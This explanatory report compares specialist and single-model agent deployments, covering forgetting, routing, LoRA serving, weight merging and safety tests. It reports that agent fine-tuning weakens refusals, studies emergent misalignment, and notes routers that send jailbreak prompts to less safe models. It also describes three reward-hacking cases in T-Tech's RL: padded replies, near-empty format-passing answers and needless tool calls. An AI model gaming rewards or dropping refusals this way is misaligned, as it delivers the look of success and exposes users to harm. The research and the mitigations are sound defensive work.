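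The first few words of a reply explain part of the effect. Before fine-tuning, every refusal by Llama on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Agent data contains only replies that start on the task, so fine-tuning makes the model far more likely to begin its replies that way. When Hahm and colleagues forced every reply to begin with "I can't", the fine-tuned model refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

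They then had a language model propose other opening phrases and kept those that best preserved both refusals and performance on ordinary tasks. This raised the refusal rate by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on coding tasks, while the success rate on ordinary tasks fell by about 2 points.

### Broad misalignment from narrow data

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes weaker refusals from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the original 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions that weren't about programming. Most of the effect disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as teaching material, which suggests that the apparent intent mattered more than the code.

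Later work has found the effect less common. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication in which only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across training seeds, with the effect concentrated in the largest models. Another study found a misalignment rate well under 1%, still about ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that narrow training strengthens a persona the model already contained. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this, since a model's internal activations before fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues instead that part of the effect may come from superficial features of the data.

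No method yet reliably prevents the misalignment that narrow fine-tuning can cause. One group tried four pre-training datasets, and the misalignment appeared with all of them. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of that effect depended on the length of the answers. Once the lengths matched, further training could make the same model misaligned again.

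A team training on ordinary repair or browsing data is more likely to see weaker refusals than emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is a greater concern if the data contains many examples of harmful work, such as insecure code presented as a normal answer.

### Transfer from office work to software

Narrow training can also help with work outside its subject. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks, none of them in software engineering. The tasks involved spreadsheets, calendars, files, web browsers and the command line, and a successful run typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. Training began with 3,000 successful runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, and continued with RL on the same tasks.

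Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, a gain of about 42 tasks out of 731. That is roughly 2.6 standard errors, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, but this is a difference of two or three tasks and weak evidence of improvement. Scores on three other tool-use benchmarks rose by 3.5 to 9.6 points, and the largest gain was on a benchmark that shares some tools with the training tasks.

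The model also ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts at SWE-Bench Pro software tasks, up from 38%, and added an average of 112 lines of code per task, down from 416. Mehta and colleagues describe this as more careful checking and more targeted editing, which are also useful in office tasks.

Mehta and colleagues did not test the SFT stage separately, so the model could have learned these habits from Kimi K2.6's runs rather than from RL. They also completed only one full training run. In RL, second and third passes over the same tasks made the model worse.

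The result is easier to reconcile with the losses Shibaev and colleagues found if a task's format matters more than its subject. The office-trained model still worked in many steps with tools on all five benchmarks, whereas Shibaev and colleagues tested repair agents by asking them for a single reply. The office tasks also covered 27 categories, so the training was narrow only in leaving out software.

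### Comparing the remedies

Replay, which mixes general data into the specialist's training, can fail when the new task is very different from the old ones. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) trained small vision-language models to control robots, and one model's score on an object recognition test fell from 88.9% to almost zero. Adding one general example for every robot example did not prevent this. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B-Base on its own agent dataset, which was designed for variety, preserved more general ability than training on the other agent datasets it compared.

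A few examples of the missing skill can work better than a lot of general data. Chung and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover on 100 runs in which a model searched a library of theorems, repeated 128 times. Its function-calling accuracy recovered from 4.6% to 83.8%. The runs contained no general function calls, so the skill had evidently survived the specialist training. After the extra training, the model solved eight more problems on one mathematics benchmark and five fewer on another. Blending the specialist's weights with those of its starting model worked less well, because tool use returned only as theorem proving declined.

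Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how the weights can change. It freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here the rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α scales the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

LoRA does not by itself prevent forgetting. Shibaev and colleagues used it to train six specialists, each on a single Django task, and scores on other tasks fell in 13 of 18 comparisons. A 32B model trained to complete methods lost 22.8 points at fixing them. Mehta and colleagues also used LoRA, at rank 32, and saw gains on all five outside benchmarks, so the choice of training tasks probably mattered more than the adapter.

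LoRA does not protect safety either. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA training on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in two models, and even rank-1 adapters can produce emergent misalignment.

A drift penalty, like the one in GRPO, grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the starting model. One common measure of the distance is

D = Σ π₀(y) · log(π₀(y)/π(y))

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the starting model and the specialist give to a reply y. If the starting model refuses a request 90% of the time and the specialist 10%, those two outcomes alone give D = 1.76. If both refuse 90% of the time, they give zero.

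*Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot-control models, cites evidence that forgetting increases with this distance. That is a reason to try a penalty, but it doesn't show how much a penalty helps. Mehta and colleagues used a similar penalty, but its weight was only 0.001 and they had no run without it for comparison. A penalty calculated on repair prompts does not directly preserve function calling, so the team should also include prompts for the skills it wants to keep.

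| Remedy | Where it was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, half general data | Vision skills after robot training | Did not prevent the loss |
| 100 runs of the missing skill | Function calling in Goedel-Prover | 4.6% → 83.8%, against 89.4% originally |
| LoRA on one coding task | 18 comparisons on other coding tasks | 13 losses, 5 gains |
| LoRA on varied office tasks | Five outside benchmarks | Five gains |
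| Chosen opening phrases | Harmful web and coding tasks | Refusals up 68 and 45 points |

Using RL instead of SFT may limit drift without a penalty. SFT raises the probability of a recorded action even if the starting model was very unlikely to take it, whereas RL adjusts the probability of actions the model already takes. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, a WebShop specialist's score on that task went from 86.5 to 86.3 after further training in a crafting game. RL does not always prevent losses, however, since Ding and colleagues' model lost almost nine points in mathematics during later RL stages.

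### Tests before deployment

A team should run the following tests on both the specialist and its starting model to tell new faults from old ones.

1. Test the main task in the harness, software version and context length that users will have. For a coding agent, use issues that people opened after the training data ends.
2. Repeat the test in a second harness. Count unreadable tool calls, calls to missing tools and repeated actions separately from wrong answers, because a translator or a small amount of extra training may fix them.
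3. Test a few skills outside the main task, including some that need a different kind of reply. For a repair agent, these could be a single function call, a plain question and a fix without tools.
4. Rewrite some of the code without changing what it does, then test again. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) found average losses of 1.3 to 3.7 points across four models in two harnesses. A much larger loss suggests that the specialist relies on superficial details. Results for single tasks are very noisy even with 20 runs each, so the team should average over many tasks.
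5. Give the model harmful tasks of the kind its tools make possible, and record refusals, completions and failed attempts separately. Include harmless requests that sound risky, to check that it does not refuse too much.
6. Ask open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. Compare the answers with those of a control model trained on harmless data in the same format, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* does for eight kinds of misbehaviour.

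Worse performance on other tasks may be acceptable if the specialist will receive only the kind of work it trained on. Weaker refusals still need fixing, because that work can include harmful requests.

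## Running several specialists or one model

Running several specialists requires a router, a program that chooses a model for each request. If it chooses wrongly, a specialist receives work outside its specialty. Each specialist also needs its own memory, spare capacity for busy periods, and separate updates and tests. A single model needs no router, and all its tasks share one pool of hardware, but they also all depend on the same weights.

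### How routing errors reduce the specialists' lead

Suppose a share qᵢ of requests belong to task i, and the router recognises them with probability aᵢ. Write sᵢ for the right specialist's score on that task and oᵢ for the average score of the other specialists on it. Then

expected success = Σᵢ qᵢ · [aᵢsᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)oᵢ]

If a single model scores mᵢ on the task, the specialists do better only when the routing accuracy exceeds

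(mᵢ − oᵢ) / (sᵢ − oᵢ)

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores needed for this calculation. The T-Tech team trained three 32B specialists, one each for general requests, instruction following and function calling, then merged them. The table assumes that misrouted requests split evenly between the two wrong specialists.

| Benchmark | Right specialist | Average of the other two | Merged model | Break-even routing accuracy |
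|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Tech's internal requests | 70.73 | 63.52 | 69.57 | 84% |
| Instruction following, Russian | 82.70 | 77.85 | 79.90 | 42% |
| Function calling, Russian | 66.73 | 57.69 | 65.96 | 91% |
| Function calling, English | 72.25 | 68.35 | 72.27 | Over 100% |

If the first three kinds of request were equally common, perfect routing would put the specialists 1.6 points ahead on average. Misrouting a tenth of the requests would cut that lead to 0.9 points.

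The specialist's lead is clearly larger than the noise only in instruction following. When T-Tech repeated the merge with different checkpoints of the specialists, the merged model's scores on these benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points. Instruction following is also the hardest of the three to route, because a request for a summary in a fixed format is both a general request and a formatting task. Function calls are easy to recognise (T-Tech finds them with a simple text pattern), but the function-calling specialist has little or no lead.

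Sending a request to the wrong specialist does more harm when that specialist has lost the ability to do the task. Goedel-Prover-V2's function-calling accuracy had dropped to 4.6%, so it would fail almost every function-calling request sent to it by mistake.

### How well routers work

Most research on routers is about predicting which of several general models will answer a particular question correctly. The usual upper limit is an oracle, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever the pool contains one. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by 0.22 percentage points on average, and the best results were 11 to 29 points below the oracle. One of the simplest methods, which looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them, ranked in the top two on every benchmark.

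Thirteen times as many training questions, larger text encoders and full fine-tuning together improved eight routers by an average of 1.24 points, which did not close the gap. The routers had mostly learned which models are good in general, so they failed on questions that only a few models could answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMRouterBench* that several recent routers, including a commercial one, did not reliably beat the best single model. Much of the gain from the better routers seemed to come from distinguishing broad subjects, such as mathematics and code.

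Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models on 294 questions of seven types. The best single model answered 245 correctly, and an oracle that chose the best model for each question would have reached 274. Assigning one model to each question type recovered 21 of those 29 extra answers. An assignment that also considered language and price answered 262 questions for $3.33, against $7.69 for the best single model. These results are encouraging for a team with specialists, because its router only has to recognise the type of task.

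These gains are probably overstated, because Lee chose the assignments and scored them on the same questions. They also depend on knowing each question's type, which a deployed router may have to infer. T-Tech's classifier, which sorts requests into types such as summarisation and information extraction, agreed with human annotators on 90.6% to 99.6% of requests, depending on the type. Those figures cover only requests on which the annotators agreed with one another, so they leave out the most ambiguous ones.

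Routing between adapters can lose more. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) tested this on tasks that included WebNLG, which involves turning structured data into sentences. It reports a word-overlap score of 72.4 with the right adapter and 68.1 when the router chose the adapter. The score fell to 51.1 when the pool had no adapter for the task, so a router also needs a sensible default for unfamiliar work.

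The team with three jobs may not need a learned router. If repair requests come from a code-hosting site and function calls from a calendar app, the team can set each application to call its own specialist. Jobs that need more than one specialist are harder. A repair agent that has to read documentation on a website could hand over to the browsing specialist, but that model would have to process the whole history of the run again.

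### Full copies or adapters on one base

Separate specialists do not have to be separate full models. With LoRA, the specialists share one unchanged base model, and each adds its own small correction. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) compares the memory needed for N specialists:

full copies: N × B

adapters: B + N × A

where B is the size of the base model and A the size of one adapter. The example below uses sizes from Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, for adapters of rank 64 and models stored at about two bytes per weight.

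| Memory in GB | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65 | 60 |
| One adapter | 0.70 | 6.18 |
| 3 full copies | 195 | 180 |
| Base and 3 adapters | 67 | 79 |
| 20 full copies | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| Base and 20 adapters | 79 | 184 |

The second model's adapters are nearly nine times as large because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains 128 small sub-networks, and the adapter needs a correction for every one.

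The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, about 0.25 GB per 1,024 tokens for Qwen3-32B, so a repair run of 65,536 tokens takes 16 GB. On a 96 GB GPU, a full copy leaves 31 GB, just short of the 32 GB that two such runs need, even before counting other working memory. The base with three adapters leaves 29 GB, which is also too little for two.

If the team has three of these GPUs, using full copies limits each GPU to one job. With adapters, each GPU can hold the base model and all three adapters, so all three GPUs can work on repairs when demand for them is high. Being able to shift GPUs between jobs may matter more than the saved memory.

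Adapters need not reduce quality. *LoRA Primer*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning in RL, even at low rank. But adapters slow the model down when many are active. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, for a batch of 256 requests on Mistral-7B, the time per generated token rose from 36 to 80 milliseconds when the number of active adapters increased from 8 to 128. Part of the delay came from software that reserved room for the whole batch for every adapter, even if few requests used it. Three adapters should cause much less delay.

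Larger collections of adapters may not fit in GPU memory. Chen and colleagues served 256 adapters for Mixtral 8x7B, each taking 1.69 GB. When only a small share fit in memory at once, the slowest 5% of requests waited up to hundreds of seconds for a first token. The target was 0.25 seconds. On average, keeping the adapters on a separate server let the system handle about three times as many requests within its latency limits.

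### Spare capacity for uneven demand

Full copies waste hardware when demand is uneven, because each needs enough capacity for its own peak. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case at Alibaba Cloud, where 94% of 779 models received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of the GPUs. *C2CServe* (2026) analyses another Alibaba record, in which the median active model was idle in 96% of hours and one model's peak often fell in another's quiet period. A shared model can use the same capacity for peaks that fall at different times.

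Several models can take turns on the same GPU, but long requests limit the saving. If requests for each of M models arrive at random at a rate λ and take an average time T to serve, the expected number of models in use at any moment is

M · (1 − e^(−λT))

If 100 models each receive a request every 27 seconds on average, and each request takes 17 seconds, about 47 models are in use at once. Agent runs are much longer. If each of the team's three specialists receives a ten-minute run every ten minutes on average, about 1.9 of them are in use at once, so sharing GPUs between them would save about one GPU in three but sometimes make a run wait.

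Newer systems switch models partway through a request. Xiang and colleagues used this method to cut the GPUs for a group of models from 1,192 to 213. Switching has to be fast to free much GPU time. In *ModelLess*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a week of traffic on 1,100 GPUs that served rarely used models at Ant Group. They calculated that other work could use up to 38% of the GPU time if an inactive model took five seconds to become ready, but less than 8% if it took four minutes. Three busy specialists would leave less GPU time idle than these rarely used models did.

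### T-Tech's move to one model

T-Tech's platform had accumulated many models because teams kept using old ones after new ones arrived. Six months after its introduction, the merged 32B model was serving 116 million requests a month, half of the platform's traffic, from over 200 internal applications. It handled 45 requests a second on average and 110 at peak, running as 16 to 48 copies with one GPU each.

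Tsymboi and colleagues report that their merged model's cost per token is 2.8 to 3.9 times lower than that of Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is about seven times larger. The merged model scored slightly higher on T-Tech's tests of internal requests and function calling, but lower on searching internal documents (0.557 against 0.669). A few teams switched back because they needed stronger agent abilities, which is a warning for a team whose jobs include software repair and browsing.

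That saving comes from using a smaller model. To see what consolidation adds, write the cost as

cost per token = hourly cost of the GPUs / (tokens per hour at full load × share of capacity in use)

A smaller model lowers the cost at full load, while consolidation raises the share of capacity in use. Three 32B specialists that were all kept busy would cost roughly the same per token as the merged model. In an invented example where separate models use 20% of their capacity and a shared one uses 50%, consolidation would cut the cost by a further factor of 2.5. T-Tech gives no separate figure for the saving from consolidation. Its old models were mostly general ones that different teams had picked, so the move did not test replacing specialists.

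A specialist may add little overall when few requests need it. About 12% of T-Tech's requests involved tools, and the specialist scored 0.77 points above the merged model on Russian function calls. Perfect routing would therefore raise the average over all requests by only about 0.09 points.

### Specialist weights and specialist harnesses

A specialist agent can differ from a general one in its weights, its harness (its tools and how it is organised) or both. Soni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, built OpenHands-Versa, a single agent that can run code, search, browse the web and view files. It beat specialist agent systems by 9.1 points on SWE-Bench Multimodal (software repairs involving images), 1.3 on GAIA and 9.1 on The Agent Company, a simulated workplace. The experiment compares harnesses, so it gives little evidence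 about whether separately trained weights help.

Specialist harnesses can still help on narrow, predictable work. In *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, Wandabwa, Borman and colleagues tested one that turns business-process diagrams into working programs. The resulting programs used tools correctly 9 to 20 percentage points more often than those from general coding agents, and the tokens needed to generate them cost over 95% less. A team can get this kind of benefit from a single model by giving each job its own harness, with no extra weights to store. It makes sense to try that before training a specialist.

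### Updates, faults and access

Separate models let a team improve function calling without changing how well software repair works. They also limit the damage from a faulty update. For example, an early version of T-Tech's instruction-following training taught a model to satisfy formatting rules with almost empty answers. In a separate specialist, that fault would affect only the requests routed to that model, and the team could restore the old version without undoing improvements to the others.

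Adapters keep only part of this independence. Each adapter is a correction to one base model, so replacing the base means retraining and retesting every adapter. A fault in the base or the router can affect every job.

Separate weights can also limit access to data. A model trained on one team's private code may reproduce parts of it, so the company can restrict that specialist to people who are already allowed to see the code. A pooled or merged model has no such boundary within its weights. The company has to restrict access by user identity, since a router that chooses a specialist based only on the content of a request could give an unauthorized person access.

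Using one model instead of specialists reduces testing only if the team can combine its updates. Suppose each of three jobs needs one update a month. With specialists, the team runs three task tests and three sets of safety tests. With one model and a single combined release, it runs three task tests and one set of safety tests. If it releases the three changes to the single model separately, it runs nine task tests and three sets of safety tests, because any change could harm any job.

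Specialists that do harmless work still need the safety tests, because training on ordinary agent data can weaken refusals. Routing can make this worse. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which routers sent some jailbreak prompts (written to get around a model's refusals) to weaker and less safe models. An attacker who learns how the router works could disguise a harmful request as a job for the least safe specialist. The team therefore has to test every model directly, then test the whole system with harmful requests disguised as each specialist's job.

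## Merging the weights of specialists

A team that has trained specialists but wants to run a single model can combine their weights arithmetically, without further training. The merged model is the same size as one specialist and takes the same compute to run. How much of each specialist's skill it keeps depends on whether the specialists share a starting model and on how much of each one's weight changes from training the formula preserves.

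### Why the specialists need a common starting model

Two networks can give the same outputs with their units in a different order. Suppose one network has a unit that responds to brackets followed by a unit that responds to quotation marks, and another has the same units in the opposite order. Averaging their weights produces two identical units, each an average of the bracket unit and the quotation mark unit. Networks trained from different random weights have this problem throughout. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reorders one network's units to match the other's before combining the networks.

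Specialists fine-tuned from the same model already have their units in the same order. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this shared starting model as the most important condition for merging. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that the specialists stay in the same basin, a region of low loss around the starting model.

A team can check this by testing models along the straight line between specialists A and B:

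θ(s) = (1 − s) · θ_A + s · θ_B, for s between 0 and 1

If the loss rises in the middle, there is a barrier between the two models, and their average will probably work badly. This can happen even when both models share a starting point. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned text classifiers on three tasks and found that the models for each task formed separate clusters. Models within a cluster had no barrier between them, but some pairs from different clusters had large ones. The clusters corresponded to different ways of solving the task.

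Specialists can also become incompatible when changes in one layer compensate for changes in another. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. One version has a = 1 and b = 4, and another has a = 4 and b = 1, so both multiply the input by 4. Averaging their weights gives a = b = 2.5, which multiplies the input by 6.25.

*Train Together or Merge Later?* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind in robot-control models trained from the same base model. When each specialist adapted its own layers for reading and producing movements, the merged models averaged 17.0% success on 18 kitchen tasks across four merging methods. When every specialist kept the base model's version of those layers, the average was 52.8%. Before merging, the specialists did about equally well either way (64.1% and 65.6%), so testing them individually would not have revealed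 the problem. A language-model team can take a similar precaution by giving all its specialists the same vocabulary and tool-call format.

### The formulas

Let θ₀ be the starting model's weights and θᵢ those of specialist i. The task vector τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ lists how much training changed each weight. With K specialists, **averaging** gives

θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_K) / K

**Task arithmetic** replaces the division by K with a scale λ that the team chooses by testing:

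θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_K)

A more general version gives each specialist its own coefficient, and the coefficients need not add up to 1. Their scale matters more as the number of specialists grows. If five task vectors point in unrelated directions, averaging keeps only about a fifth of each, which may be why plain averaging did so much worse than the other methods in *To Mix or To Merge*.

**TIES**, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TIES-Merging*, addresses two problems: small changes that are mostly noise, and specialists that change the same weight in opposite directions. It has three steps:

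1. Trim each task vector by setting all but its largest entries to zero. The usual setting keeps the largest 20%.
2. For each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the nonzero entries with that sign, then multiply by λ and add the result to θ₀.

Take a repair specialist and a browsing specialist with five weights each, and keep the three largest changes in each.

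| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Browsing | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| Repair, trimmed | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Browsing, trimmed | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Sign of the total | + | + | none | + | − |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.35 | −0.45 |

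The two specialists change weight 2 in opposite directions. The changes sum to 0.6, so TIES keeps repair's 0.9 and drops browsing's −0.3. Weights 4 and 5 each have only one change left after trimming, and TIES keeps it in full. With two specialists, TIES always keeps the larger of two opposing changes, whether or not it matters more for the model's performance.

**SLERP** (spherical linear interpolation) combines two models along an arc instead of a straight line:

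[sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] · θ_A + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] · θ_B

Ω is the angle between the two weight vectors, and t sets the balance between them. At t = ½, vectors at right angles are each multiplied by 0.71 instead of 0.5, so the result keeps its full length. But the complete weights of two specialists trained from the same starting model are almost parallel, so SLERP gives nearly the same result as a weighted average. SLERP merges two models at a time, so merging three takes two steps.

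### A test of merging against joint RL on AppWorld

McClendon compared merging with joint RL on AppWorld. One Qwen3-8B specialist trained on difficulty-1 tasks, another trained on difficulty-2 tasks, and a third model trained jointly on both sets. All three used LoRA at rank 16, six attempts per task and about ten rounds of RL. For each run, McClendon kept the checkpoint with the highest training reward, because rewards fell sharply after the peak.

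McClendon then merged the two specialists with TIES and with RAM+. RAM+ averages the two changes when both specialists altered a weight, and multiplies the change by up to 1.2 when only one did. The test set had 168 new tasks, including 63 of difficulty 3, a level none of the models had trained on. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the average share of each task's tests that passed.

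| Model | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | All tasks | 95% interval | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 15.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 6.6 | – | – |
| Difficulty-1 specialist | 31.6 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 12.5 | 7.7–17.9 | 37.9 |
| Difficulty-2 specialist | 29.8 | 10.4 | 1.6 | 13.7 | 8.9–19.0 | 52.3 |
| TIES merge | 35.1 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 9.5–19.6 | 44.6 |
| RAM+ merge | 36.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 10.1–20.8 | 45.9 |
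| Joint RL | 36.8 | 10.4 | 1.6 | 16.1 | 10.7–21.4 | 53.9 |

The five trained models solved between 21 and 27 tasks, and no difference among them was significant. The base model solved 11, according to an outside report that gives no results for individual tasks. McClendon concludes that every trained model beat the base, but comparing the difficulty-1 specialist's 21 with the base model's 11 gives a p-value of about 0.09.

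These results do not prove that merging is as good as joint RL. The joint model beat the RAM+ merge by one task and the two disagreed on 27, which gives a 95% interval for the true difference of about −5.5 to +6.7 points. Joint RL gained only 9.5 points over the base, so merging could have lost most of that gain. Showing that two such models differ by less than 3 points would require at least 690 tasks at the same rate of disagreement.

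The two specialists had also barely specialised. One solved 18 difficulty-1 tasks and 2 difficulty-2 tasks, and the other solved 17 and 5. Merging models with such similar skills is an easy test, so it provides little evidence about merging a repair agent with a browsing agent.

The share of tests passed is a finer measure than task completion, and joint RL scored significantly higher on it than both merges (p = 0.005 and 0.001). The merges scored close to the average of the two specialists, 45.1%. McClendon warns against reading much into these results, because each model was trained only once and the merges beat the difficulty-2 specialist on completed tasks but lost to it on tests passed. But all the models were trained with the share of tests passed as their reward, so joint RL did better at what they were trained to do, though it would take repeated training runs to show whether that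 lead is reliable.

### Task vectors at nearly right angles

To explain why the choice of merging method made so little difference, McClendon measured the angle between the specialists' task vectors:

cosine = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. The measured cosines were 0.06 to 0.10, which correspond to angles of about 87 to 84 degrees. About 65% of the changed weights were changed in both specialists, but those changes had the same sign only 51.9% of the time, about what chance would give.

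The cosine similarity between the specialists rose from 0.002 after the first round of training to 0.10 after the ninth. Random LoRA adapters of the same shape had cosines below 0.0001, while two checkpoints from the same training run reached about 0.8, so the specialists shared a small amount of learning.

If two task vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.10, their average keeps 55% of each one's change along its own direction. The two changes don't cancel and barely reinforce each other. TIES and RAM+ rely on agreement between specialists in the signs of their weight changes or in which weights changed. Here those patterns carried almost no information, so both methods behaved much like plain averaging.

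A merge can do harm even when the cosine is near zero, because the cosine is an average over all the weights and, as McClendon notes, can hide a strong overlap in the few directions that matter most. Ding and colleagues found a related problem in their sequential RL runs, where later training harmed mathematics performance even though the gradients had been almost at right angles.

### T-Tech's specialists

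Tsymboi and colleagues tested pooling and merging on a larger model with less similar tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on three domains together, then trained three specialists from that checkpoint with GRPO and merged them with SLERP. They also trained joint models on all three rewards. The two chat columns show scores from a language-model judge, and the others show percentages.

| Model | General chat, Russian | Internal requests | Instruction following, Russian | Function calling, English | Function calling, Russian |
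|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85.8 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 63.1 | 54.0 |
| Separate SFT for each domain | 92.0 | 62.2 | 79.8 | 69.4 | 58.7 |
| Shared SFT | 92.5 | 66.0 | 78.7 | 68.6 | 58.2 |
| General specialist | 95.3 | 70.7 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 55.6 |
| Instruction specialist | 94.9 | 64.3 | 82.7 | 68.2 | 59.8 |
| Function-calling specialist | 92.1 | 62.7 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 66.7 |
| Merge of the three | 93.9 | 69.6 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 66.0 |
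| Joint RL from shared SFT | 94.0 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 70.4 | 60.9 |
| Joint RL from the general specialist, 1.7 times the budget | 94.7 | 70.5 | 78.6 | 72.1 | 65.3 |

Pooling the tasks did little harm in SFT. The shared model scored about a point or less below the separate models on instruction following and function calling, and it scored higher than they did on chat.

In RL, each specialist improved mainly on its own kind of task. The general specialist lost 2.6 points on Russian function calling, and the function-calling specialist lost 3.3 on internal requests. Instruction training also helped on other kinds of task, adding 2.4 points on general chat and 1.6 on Russian function calling.

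Joint RL from the shared checkpoint was slightly better than the merge on both chat measures. On Russian function calling it scored 60.88, against 65.96 for the merge, and on instruction following it scored lower than the checkpoint it started from. Joint RL that started from the general specialist and trained for longer scored 65.29 on function calling, which closed most of the gap.

The merge recovered 91% of the specialist's gain over the shared SFT model on Russian function calling and 75% on internal requests, but only 30% on instruction following. The longer joint run recovered none of the gain on instruction following. The merge was therefore the best of the three single models for these tasks.

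The three specialists trained for 28, 40 and 62 hours on 32 GPUs, or about 4,200 GPU-hours in total. Tsymboi and colleagues don't report GPU-hours for joint RL, and the 1.7 figure compares one joint run with another, so it doesn't show that merging took less compute.

### Three ways to exploit a reward

Each specialist learned a different way to raise its reward without performing its task better, and Tsymboi and colleagues had to correct each one separately.

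For general requests, a learned reward model scored the replies and favoured long ones. The model being trained began writing extra questions and answering them. The developers reduced the reward for replies that were long relative to a larger model's reply to the same prompt, and made the penalty for drifting from the starting model ten times larger. In tests on an 8B model, replies on the Russian chat benchmark averaged 1,220 tokens, compared with 2,064 under an earlier method that scored about the same.

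The almost empty answers in instruction following arose because programs checked only whether each reply obeyed the stated rules. Asked a statistics question and told to make the first letters of the lines spell "EXAMPLE", the model wrote only those seven letters. The developers therefore added a quality test. If V is the positive reward from the rule checks, the final reward became

V + 1 if the reply's quality score is above the threshold, and V − 0.5 if it is not

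The threshold for each prompt was the average quality score of eight replies from a larger model.

For function calling, the reward was 1 for an exactly correct call, or for a reply without a call when none was needed. Most training examples needed a call, so the model learned to make one when in doubt. The developers kept the reward but changed the data so that 20% of the examples were text replies. They removed the necessary tool from a tenth of those, making it correct to decline. In a test at 32B, adding such cases raised the share of unsuitable requests for which the model correctly made no call from 78.3% to 88.5%.

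Such faults are easier to trace when specialists are trained in separate runs. In a joint run, adding text replies to discourage needless calls would also change the balance between domains. A team can still use the corrected rewards in a joint run afterwards.

### The joint RL sweep at 8B

Before the 32B runs, Tsymboi and colleagues tried several forms of joint RL on Qwen3-8B. The first entry in each group in the table is the checkpoint from which that group's runs started.

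| Training | Instruction following, Russian | Function calling, English | Function calling, Russian | Internal requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared SFT, before RL** | 73.1 | 61.2 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| Calls and instructions | 80.1 | 54.5 | 49.0 | 57.2 |
| All three domains | 68.7 | 62.3 | 54.1 | 62.4 |
| All three, one domain per batch | 73.7 | 62.1 | 54.2 | 61.1 |
| **General specialist, before joint RL** | 72.7 | 60.8 | 52.5 | 58.3 |
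| 80% calls, 20% instructions | 78.0 | 63.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 |
| 65% calls, 35% instructions | 80.0 | 63.8 | 55.2 | 61.6 |
| 50% calls, 50% instructions | 77.9 | 63.4 | 55.1 | 60.5 |
| 71% calls, 29% instructions, 1.7 times the budget | 78.0 | 66.0 | 56.2 | 61.7 |

Every joint run that started from the shared SFT model missed a large gain in one domain or made another domain worse. All four mixtures improved the scores in every column when training started from the general specialist.

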